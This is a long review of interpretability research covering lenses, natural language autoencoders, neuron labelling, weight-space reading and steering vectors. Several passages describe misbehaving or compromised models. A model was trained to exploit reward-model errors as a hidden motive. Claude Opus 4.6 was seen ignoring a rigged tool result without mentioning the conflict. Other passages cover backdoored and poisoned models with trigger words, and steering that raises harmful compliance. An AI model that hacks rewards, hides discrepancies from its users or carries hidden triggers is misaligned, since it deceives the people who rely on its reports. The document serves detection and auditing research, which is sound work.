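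OmniLens also saves memory during training by comparing P and Q on only part of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, using just the 256 most probable tokens reduced peak memory from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB but raised the divergence at the last layer from 0.043 to 0.054. Accuracy fell much more in the early layers. A variant that also samples from the rest of the vocabulary nearly avoids this loss but needs 8.2 GB.

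Previous trained lenses covered models of up to 20 billion parameters, or 32 billion counting another project from the same period, so a full set of lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model is an advance. Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on Llama-3.1-405B with 96 GPUs. This shows the code runs at that size, but eight steps are too few to produce a usable lens. The reduced lenses are approximations of full-size ones. On GPT-2 Small, their top word matched the full-size lens's in 89% of cases at the last layer and 57% at the first.

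Lenses can be used to detect prompt injection, in which text inside a document tries to give the model new instructions. Pettyjohn and colleagues fitted detectors to the layer-by-layer predictions for clean prompts, then tested whether attacked prompts looked unusual by comparison. On ARC-Easy science questions, the detector for the 70-billion-parameter model rated an attacked prompt as more unusual than a clean one 80% of the time with OmniLens and 68% of the time with the logit lens.

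A lens that closely matches the model's final output can still mislead. Because it is trained to predict the model's answer, it can skip an intermediate step and show the answer before the model has computed it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds that a lens trained on the correct probabilities, instead of the model's own, may reveal structure that the model never uses.

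Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the model's last layer, at the current token and later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix replaces T, so there is no need to train a translator. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. The results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version can also show only single tokens, such as "fake", and not a whole thought such as "the user invented this company".

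### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that describes activations in full sentences. Its two language models both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, predicts the original activation from that description.

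Neither copy can do this at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the snippet's last activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Joint training follows. The verbalizer generates several descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The score is

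fraction explained = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the activations),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The summaries alone achieve 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. This led the auditors to find training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate sparse autoencoder analysis supported this, because a feature for numbers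 ending in 91 was already active on the original problem.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which AI agents had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Agents with the autoencoder succeeded in some runs without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have inherited knowledge of the motive, but an outside auditor of an open-weights model could also start from a copy. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they usually found the source almost at once.

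The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the reward model. One two-thirds of the way through did not, although it often mentioned particular habits that resulted from the motive. This matters for the versions that outsiders can download because each covers only one layer. kitft's *NLA Models* offers pairs for Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama pair uses layer 53 of 80, and the others use layers at similar depths.

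The method takes a lot of compute. For Llama-3.3-70B, the verbalizer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor 47 billion. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Neuronpedia runs the Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B versions for researchers without such hardware. By default, it allows 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or at most 1,920 descriptions an hour.

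A pair may also work on a fine-tuned copy of its model, so an auditor would not have to train a new one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve copies, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Without retraining, the verbalizers produced the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word from the text, though they might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most such copies. These modifications are small and have an obvious purpose, so the results are weak evidence about heavier retraining.

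### Fluent and wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements, and further training does not make these less frequent. Given a text on Korean history, the verbalizer may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more accurate than names and quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. These checks cover only statements about the text, because nobody has a set of correct answers for statements about what the model believes or intends.

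The reconstruction score gives little protection against false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by the released Qwen2.5-7B pair with false alternatives. Reconstruction was good overall, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance, but only about 2% of the replacements made it noticeably worse. The test is not very sensitive, since in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the true share is several times higher than 2%, most specific claims hardly affect the score, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct them.

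*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one of the released versions differently, also using the reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a version of the same description with one false claim, it ranked the right one higher in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is within the range of chance for such a small sample. Both studies are preprints by single authors, and the second is a draft, but their results fit those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted claims one at a time and found that the reconstructor could only weakly separate true claims from false ones.

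In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found some evidence that the descriptions are useful despite the errors. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age, an author's native language or a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. They also reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Some abilities, such as identifying a book's period, peaked early and then declined while the reconstruction score kept rising.

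In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first recover the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the recovered text. Their method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9.3 points better. A person can inspect the recovered text, which makes errors easier to spot, but the method cannot show much that the source text did not already contain.

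### What "legible" can mean

When researchers call a model's internals legible, they may mean that a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. This standard is the easiest to meet and provides the weakest evidence. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions, many will respond to some describable kind of text whether or not the model uses them.

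They may instead mean that the reading accounts for most of the activation. The Gemma Scope dictionaries above account for 77% to 88%, and the natural language autoencoders for 60% to 80% on different models. Lenses don't attempt this, since they match the model's output rather than rebuild the activation. High coverage limits how much a reading can leave out, but the reading can still be false, as Dingeto's false replacements showed. Nor does high coverage guarantee an explanation, since a copy of the 4,096 numbers would account for the whole activation without explaining it.

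The most demanding meaning is that editing the reading changes the model's behaviour in the way the words imply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. "Rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time and some lines came out garbled. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did with a random comparison vector, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. This result is better evidence than the rhyme, because the rhyme edit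 might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

An accurate reading can still be a poor guide to where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues used OmniLens to find where toxic words were most visible inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then subtracted a toxicity direction at each kind of location. The subtraction tended to work less well where toxicity was more visible (correlation −0.43). Editing the outputs of the feed-forward layers, where toxicity was least visible, reduced the model's toxicity the most, while editing the inputs to those layers, where a lot of it was visible, made the model more toxic.

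## Reading neurons and weights directly

Feature dictionaries, trained lenses and text decoders are extra networks, and each introduces its own errors. In autumn 2026, researchers made two separate cases for doing without them. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most of a language model's own neurons have a meaning that people can find by looking closely. Less than three weeks later, a group at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, could identify what a small network does from a printout of its weights.

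### One neuron, one main job

Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, appeared on October 15 and reversed a view he had helped to spread. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, in 2023 he launched OpenAI's automated interpretability project, which judged only about 2% of neurons readable. Results like that pushed the field away from neurons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also from October, still describes a consensus that researchers have to look for a unit other than the neuron.

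Cammarata now estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about nine in ten neuron poles do one main job, sometimes with a few minor extensions. Around 7% do two connected jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

A pole appears to be one of the two directions in which a neuron's output can move. In Qwen3 and most other current models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, so its output can be positive or negative, and a negative output has the opposite effect on the residual stream. In one of Cammarata's image-model examples, pointed shapes push a neuron one way and rounded shapes push it the other. A neuron can therefore have a different function in each direction and still have both poles pass. If 90% of poles pass, and a neuron's two poles pass or fail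 independently, then both pass in about 81% of neurons.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has left the details of the language-model experiments to a technical companion paper. The most important detail is who or what judged the labels. For GPT-2 XL, a much older model, Cammarata apparently judged them himself with the help of AI tools, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If he judged the labels for Qwen3-32B in the same way, the 90% figure measures how often someone finds a single theme when they expect one and have a capable AI model to suggest candidates.

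The figure is a share of poles. It doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour can be explained, or how much of a pole's activity the main job accounts for. In a model the size of K2-Horizon 7B, which has about 885,000 poles, the unexplained 2% to 4% would be 18,000 to 35,000 poles. Neurons are only in the feed-forward parts of the layers. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, had said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that those parts were already fairly tractable, and that attention would need a different tool.

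### Superposition or recursive generalization

Superposition is supposed to work because the unrelated concepts that share neurons rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. Cammarata proposes an alternative, recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last patterns would seem unrelated to anyone who hadn't seen the second.

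The most famous case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers cited it for years as evidence that neurons mix unrelated features arbitrarily, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded strings from web addresses. He decoded the strings and found that they were "pr" words.

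The V-shape explanation is persuasive because it also predicts which images the neuron will ignore. But a determined reader can find a link between almost any set of things. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a mostly favourable essay, Dean Ball imagines a neuron for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and points out that Italy produces them all. A useful control would mix the passages that activate two randomly chosen neurons and count how often the judge still finds one main job. The audit needs such a control because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored almost as well for interpretability as real ones.

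Researchers could also test whether neurons grow this way by following one through the checkpoints that Olmo 3 and Olmicro provide from throughout training. They could check whether the neuron picks up its meanings one neighbour at a time, which superposition gives no reason to expect.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, features could still overlap in the residual stream. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons, while superposition is the claim that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In K2-Horizon 7B, each layer has 12,288 neurons, and every neuron adds its own direction to a residual stream with 4,096 entries. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other, so the neurons' contributions must overlap even if each neuron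 responds to only one feature. Steering vectors act on this shared stream, so a vector could still disturb other information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that neurons with several meanings don't prove superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Some evidence for working with neurons doesn't depend on labels. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which means roughly that it takes no more neurons than features to account for what a model computes. They then used neurons to trace how a model arrives at an answer, which avoids the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder.

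### From 1.7% to 90%

The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things, though readers of the essay often compared them. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only 5,203 of them (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. The 90% comes from a much larger and newer model, counts poles, and requires only that each have one main job, which is a much easier test. thezvi also objects to the comparison for these reasons.

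Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise. But the standard for success differs from that of the 2023 test, and nobody knows how many of those neurons would pass the earlier test.

Interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic about the essay than other commentators. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it might be "remembered as a major moment in scientific history". IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata offers his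 view as a working hypothesis, and he calls it highly speculative that neurons might be most of what the field needs.

Nanda also doubts that anyone can be sure they fully understand a neuron. He suggests that a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

### Whether a label predicts an effect

Nanda's example is an extreme case of a common problem. A label describes the inputs that activate a neuron, but the effect of changing the neuron depends on its output weights and on every later layer. Cammarata seems to agree, since he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", which let some information through and hold the rest back. A label such as "pointed objects" doesn't describe that function.

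The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of a model's 442,368 neurons by pushing it up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Changing a single neuron can therefore redirect a whole answer, although most neurons don't have this effect for this question. The library sorts neurons by the replies they cause, without labelling them first, so it can't show whether labels predict effects. A researcher could test this by labelling the neurons, using the labels to predict which ones will change the reply, and then checking the predictions.

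Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2024 on a sparse autoencoder feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified the feature, Claude 3 Sonnet brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). If 90% of poles passed a test like that, the result would be much stronger than the audit's.

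### Giving a language model the weights

To label a neuron, researchers usually have to run the model on a lot of text. The weights contain more information than those runs can reveal. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input. For example, a model with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger phrase may look normal in every activation anyone records, but the backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights.

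On November 2, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text, with one row for each input to a layer. They asked it what a network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes their eight experiments.

| Task | Weights in the network | Result |
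|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | about 17,000 | 4 of 4 games |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | 3 of 3 shapes |
| Name a text model's training language from its middle layers | 7.2 million | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Pick the flattering model from a pair, using weights alone | 270 million | 0 of 4 attempts |
| Repair a simulated car that stalls on a ramp | 171,664 | succeeds in all 1,024 runs |
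| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,486 | scores 517 (trained network: 25) |
| Write a network that plays Go | about 1.5 million | beats a trained network of equal size |
| Stop a reasoning model from looping | about 800 million | maths score rises from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra's tools and access varied between experiments and went beyond reading the weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critique by Matthew Honnibal, who pointed out that Astra used Python in every experiment on a language model. It could also run the Go network and the reasoning model a limited number of times. With the flattering model, it succeeded only when it could see which words each model's attention picked out in prompts it had written.

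### The looping model

The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, got the most attention. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of the model's answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens, usually because it was repeating itself. Astra examined the weights and tested its ideas on practice problems in a session that lasted about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. It traced the loops to one direction that the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19 were adding to the residual stream, and subtracted this direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Afterwards, 33.1% of answers hit the limit.

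This edit resembles steering, except that it stops two layers from adding the direction in the first place. The change is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads the edited copy gets it without extra code. But the edit didn't teach the model any mathematics. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra found no edit that helped. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain on Qwen shrinks sharply under other sampling settings (the rules for picking each token).

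Kundu's replication confirms that a few edits can fix the model but raises doubts about the diagnosis. He gave the same model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with 50 test runs on batches of practice problems. Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% with edits only at the output. It rescaled the last activation, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. Rescaling alone brought the score to about 21%. Two quite different edits fixed the same fault, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor has found the cause.

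### The Alan Turing Institute's replication

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the main experiments in a three-day sprint. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. So they weren't just guessing from what they knew about games.

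Most of the information was in the first layer. Its weights correspond to squares on a 10 × 10 board, and plotting their sizes shows the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man. To see whether Astra could find anything else, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra located all nine holes and named the game every time, but it missed the kind of detail an auditor would need to know. It thought the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player actually has to choose an action that whacks them. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship, and Astra never noticed that the ship was firing them.

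The networks that Astra writes are much easier to read than trained ones. Its Breakout network in the MIT study uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated one of the new Breakout networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. That was possible because Astra had designed a set of rules and then converted them into weights. Handwritten digits have no such simple rules, and Astra's networks scored 50% on them, well below the 82% from comparing each image with the average picture of each digit and the 97% from ordinary training.

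To test auditing, Goworek and colleagues then trained small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra had to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights, without running any code. It was right in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. It was right in 7 of 10 when further training had added the poison afterwards, which could easily be luck.

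They also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, but did no better than chance when the adapter contained a backdoor. It never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. This is discouraging for people who use derivatives, because a derivative is usually made by training a known original a little further, and Astra performed worst on models made this way.

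The Turing results are preliminary. Most come from one to five runs, and the two AI models under test wrote most of the code. But other work finds similar weaknesses. When Kundu asked Opus 5.5 what language a text model had learned from, it said English in all 15 runs, although two of the three models had learned from other material. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 mistook classifiers of fast-food pictures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle photos. However, Opus 5.5 did pick Kundu's flattering Gemma models from weights alone in all six attempts, with the model's vocabulary to help it.

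### Frontier-size releases

The largest model that Astra repaired has about 800 million parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion, 1,250 times as many. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the best AI systems can read small networks and write working controllers, but can't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

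A large release is too long to read from start to finish. In the most compact format that Kundu tried, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would take up about 18 billion tokens, and Kimi K2.5 about 2.6 trillion. To examine a model of this size, an AI system has to write code that selects and combines the relevant weights, as human researchers do. Nanda similarly sees the MIT result as evidence that Astra is surprisingly good at "old school mechanistic interpretability research". Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned to do this from earlier experiments by people. Such an assistant could still be useful on the largest releases, which have far more neurons and features than people have time to inspect, but nobody has yet shown that it can find a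 hidden behaviour in a model that large.

To compare a derivative with its original number by number, or to work out from a neuron's output weights what it passes on, an examiner needs the weight files or has to ask someone who has them. Labeling neurons from the text that activates them takes less access. A company that keeps its parameters private can still make this possible by letting outsiders record activations or add a steering vector, as NDIF does with the models it hosts.

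## How reliably a vector steers the model it came from

A steering vector keeps its effect on the exact checkpoint it came from, but that effect may have been weak from the start. Published success rates on the source model range from under 20% to about 95%. Any test on a copy or a later model therefore has to start with the vector's success rate on the original. Suppose a behaviour never appears without steering. If a vector produces it in 80% of the original model's answers and 60% of a fine-tuned copy's, the copy has kept three quarters of the effect. If the vector produced it in only 10% of the original's answers, we could learn little about the copy from a poor result.

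### Scoring steered answers

Steering is easiest to measure on two-option questions. For each question, a researcher can take the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour, subtract its score for the other answer, and compare the result with and without the vector. Suppose the vector changes this difference by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 on five questions. The average change is +0.6, so the vector appears to work, but it moved the model away from the behaviour on two of the five questions.

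Free-text answers need a judge, usually another language model. The judge has to check more than the behaviour, because a model that endlessly repeats the target word expresses the concept strongly but gives a useless answer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counts a harmful answer only if its coherence score is above 50. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, so expressing the concept strongly can't make up for broken text.

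Steering can also change behaviours it was not meant to change, and a test that scores only the target behaviour will not detect these side effects. *SteeringControl* (2025) compares five popular methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It measures how well they steer bias, harmful output and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), and how they affect other behaviours, such as flattery and commonsense moral judgment.

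Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering with random vectors made models comply with more harmful requests. A drop in refusals is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents refusal, unless the drop is larger than the one caused by a random vector of equal length.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure computer code, averaged the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and added the resulting vector to the original. The steered model gave more harmful answers as they raised the strength, until the text degenerated and the harmfulness score fell. Steering middle-to-late layers generally had the strongest and most stable effect, though the effect varied a lot between models of different sizes.

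Text breaks down at high steering strengths partly because the rescaling before each layer weakens the activation's original content. Adding a vector at right angles to the activation reduces that content to 89% of its former strength if the vector is half as long as the activation, and to 32% if it is three times as long. The vector is also the same for every token, so later layers have less to distinguish one token from another. Any bad token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next, so errors accumulate.

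Too little strength is also a problem. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained vectors on examples of nine behaviours in 18 models and measured how much of the effect remained when the strength changed. A typical vector kept at least 90% of its effect between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained strength, and at least half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. Halving or doubling the strength would therefore lose more than half of a typical vector's effect.

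No single steering strength suits every concept or model, so researchers try several. In one experiment in *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tried six strengths and two sets of layers for each steering method. The best of these twelve settings will look better than it is on the prompts used to select it, so it is important to use different prompts for the final test. Gröger and colleagues used 200 instructions to choose the strength and 800 others to measure the result.

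The best choice of layers also differs between models. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 25 concepts on two Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with the vector added at all layers, while the 70-billion-parameter model did best with about 70 of its 80 layers and nearly as well with half of them. Vectors added at many layers accumulate in the residual stream, so a strength that suits one layer may be far too high when applied at thirty.

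### The Recursive Feature Machine and 512 concepts

The published steering test with the most concepts appeared in *Science* on February 19, 2026. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues looked for vectors for 512 concepts in openly available models, including Llama and DeepSeek. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept and steering toward it took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one A100 GPU. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples from the five classes of concept: fears (marriage, buttons), experts (medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for a place (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). To find the "conspiracy theorist" vector, the researchers used 100 prompts about conspiracies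 and 100 that were not.

They computed the vectors with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, which Beaglehole and colleagues describe in an early version of the work. At each layer, the algorithm takes the activations for the training prompts, labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. It then fits a function f that predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two activations x and z is

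K(x, z) = exp(−(1/L) · √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z))),

where L sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts toward the distance. At first all directions count equally. The algorithm then computes the gradient of f at every training example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the prediction fastest. It updates M to

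M = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where n is the number of examples. Directions that affect the prediction now count for more, and the algorithm fits f again with the new M.

After several rounds, the steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, roughly the direction that the gradients have most in common. An eigenvector can point either way along its line, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the sign for which activations further along the vector tend to have the label 1. It also scales the vector to length 1. Steering then works as before, by adding a multiple of the vector at each layer. The method differs from the plain average in how it finds the direction. Unlike the difference of the two groups' mean activations, the fitted function can follow a curved boundary between the groups.

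How much the method of finding the vector matters depends on the behaviour. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript and had GPT-4o rate the results from 1 to 5. The Recursive Feature Machine did best overall, ahead of the difference of means, and the leading principal component (the direction along which the differences between examples vary most) produced no valid translations. They also checked 15 of the top-rated programs by hand. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other did so once an extra curly brace was removed. For translation into Mandarin, German and Spanish, all the methods worked about equally well.

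In another test, they steered Llama-3.1-8B between two people called Newton. With a vector for Cam Newton, the American football player, the model answered "What is Newton known for?" with an account of his career. With a principal-component vector, it said he played basketball for the Lakers, and with one from linear regression, it said Newton invented baseball. When the researchers asked about Cam Newton and steered toward Isaac, the steering worked as intended but made the answer false. The model gave Cam Newton's dates as 1646–1727 and listed the *Principia* among his works.

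Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that steering this way works at all. The algorithm searches for a direction that separates two groups of activations, and nothing guarantees that moving a member of one group along that direction turns it into a sensible member of the other. English and Chinese text, for example, are easy to distinguish by their characters, but that doesn't explain why adding the vector that separates them should produce a translation.

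### One token decides whether a fear is steerable

Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include an author of the *Science* paper, repeated the 512-concept test on Llama-3.1-8B and varied only the token at which they recorded the activation. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which mark where the assistant's answer should begin: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Researchers record the activation at one of these tokens, and the original study used the closing marker.

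| Class of concept | Closing marker (original choice) | Opening marker | Chosen separately for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Fondness for a place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

The figures show the share of successful steering in each class. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving two tokens back from the closing marker makes about three quarters of fears steerable. Someone who used only the closing marker would wrongly conclude that the model has no usable direction for most of them. The researchers saw a similar pattern with four other ways of computing the vector, including the difference of means.

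Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers allows about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to test. For the last column, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the tokens using the model's attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. The prompts that contain the concept start with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and at each layer the researchers picked the token with the most attention to that prefix.

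They also replaced the labels of 1 with the amount of attention to the prefix. A prefix about being afraid of snakes should strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affect the answer to "What color is the sky?". Giving both prompts the same label trains the algorithm to treat the concept as equally active in both. With the new labels, the success rate rose above 90%, and the complete method reached about 95%.

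This complicates a claim in the *Science* paper. UC San Diego quotes the research team as observing that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", which is encouraging for anyone who plans to compute new vectors on each release. But Llama-3.1-8B went from 49.3% to about 95% without any change to the model. If a fixed recipe happens to suit the prompt format of newer models, they will look more steerable than older ones even if they aren't. A fair comparison would have to tune the recipe separately for each model.

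### Prompts that move the wrong way

A vector can also steer a behaviour successfully on average and still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts, as Tan and colleagues found in 2024. They found other behaviours that couldn't be steered at all. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. Braun chose this model and these behaviours because Tan and colleagues had found that steering worked on some of them and failed on others. The behaviours are tested with two-option questions about how an assistant acts and what personality it claims to have.

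Braun found two measurements that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is directional agreement, or how closely the activation differences of individual contrast pairs line up with their average. For a pair's difference dᵢ and the steering vector v, it uses the cosine similarity,

cos(dᵢ, v) = (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖),

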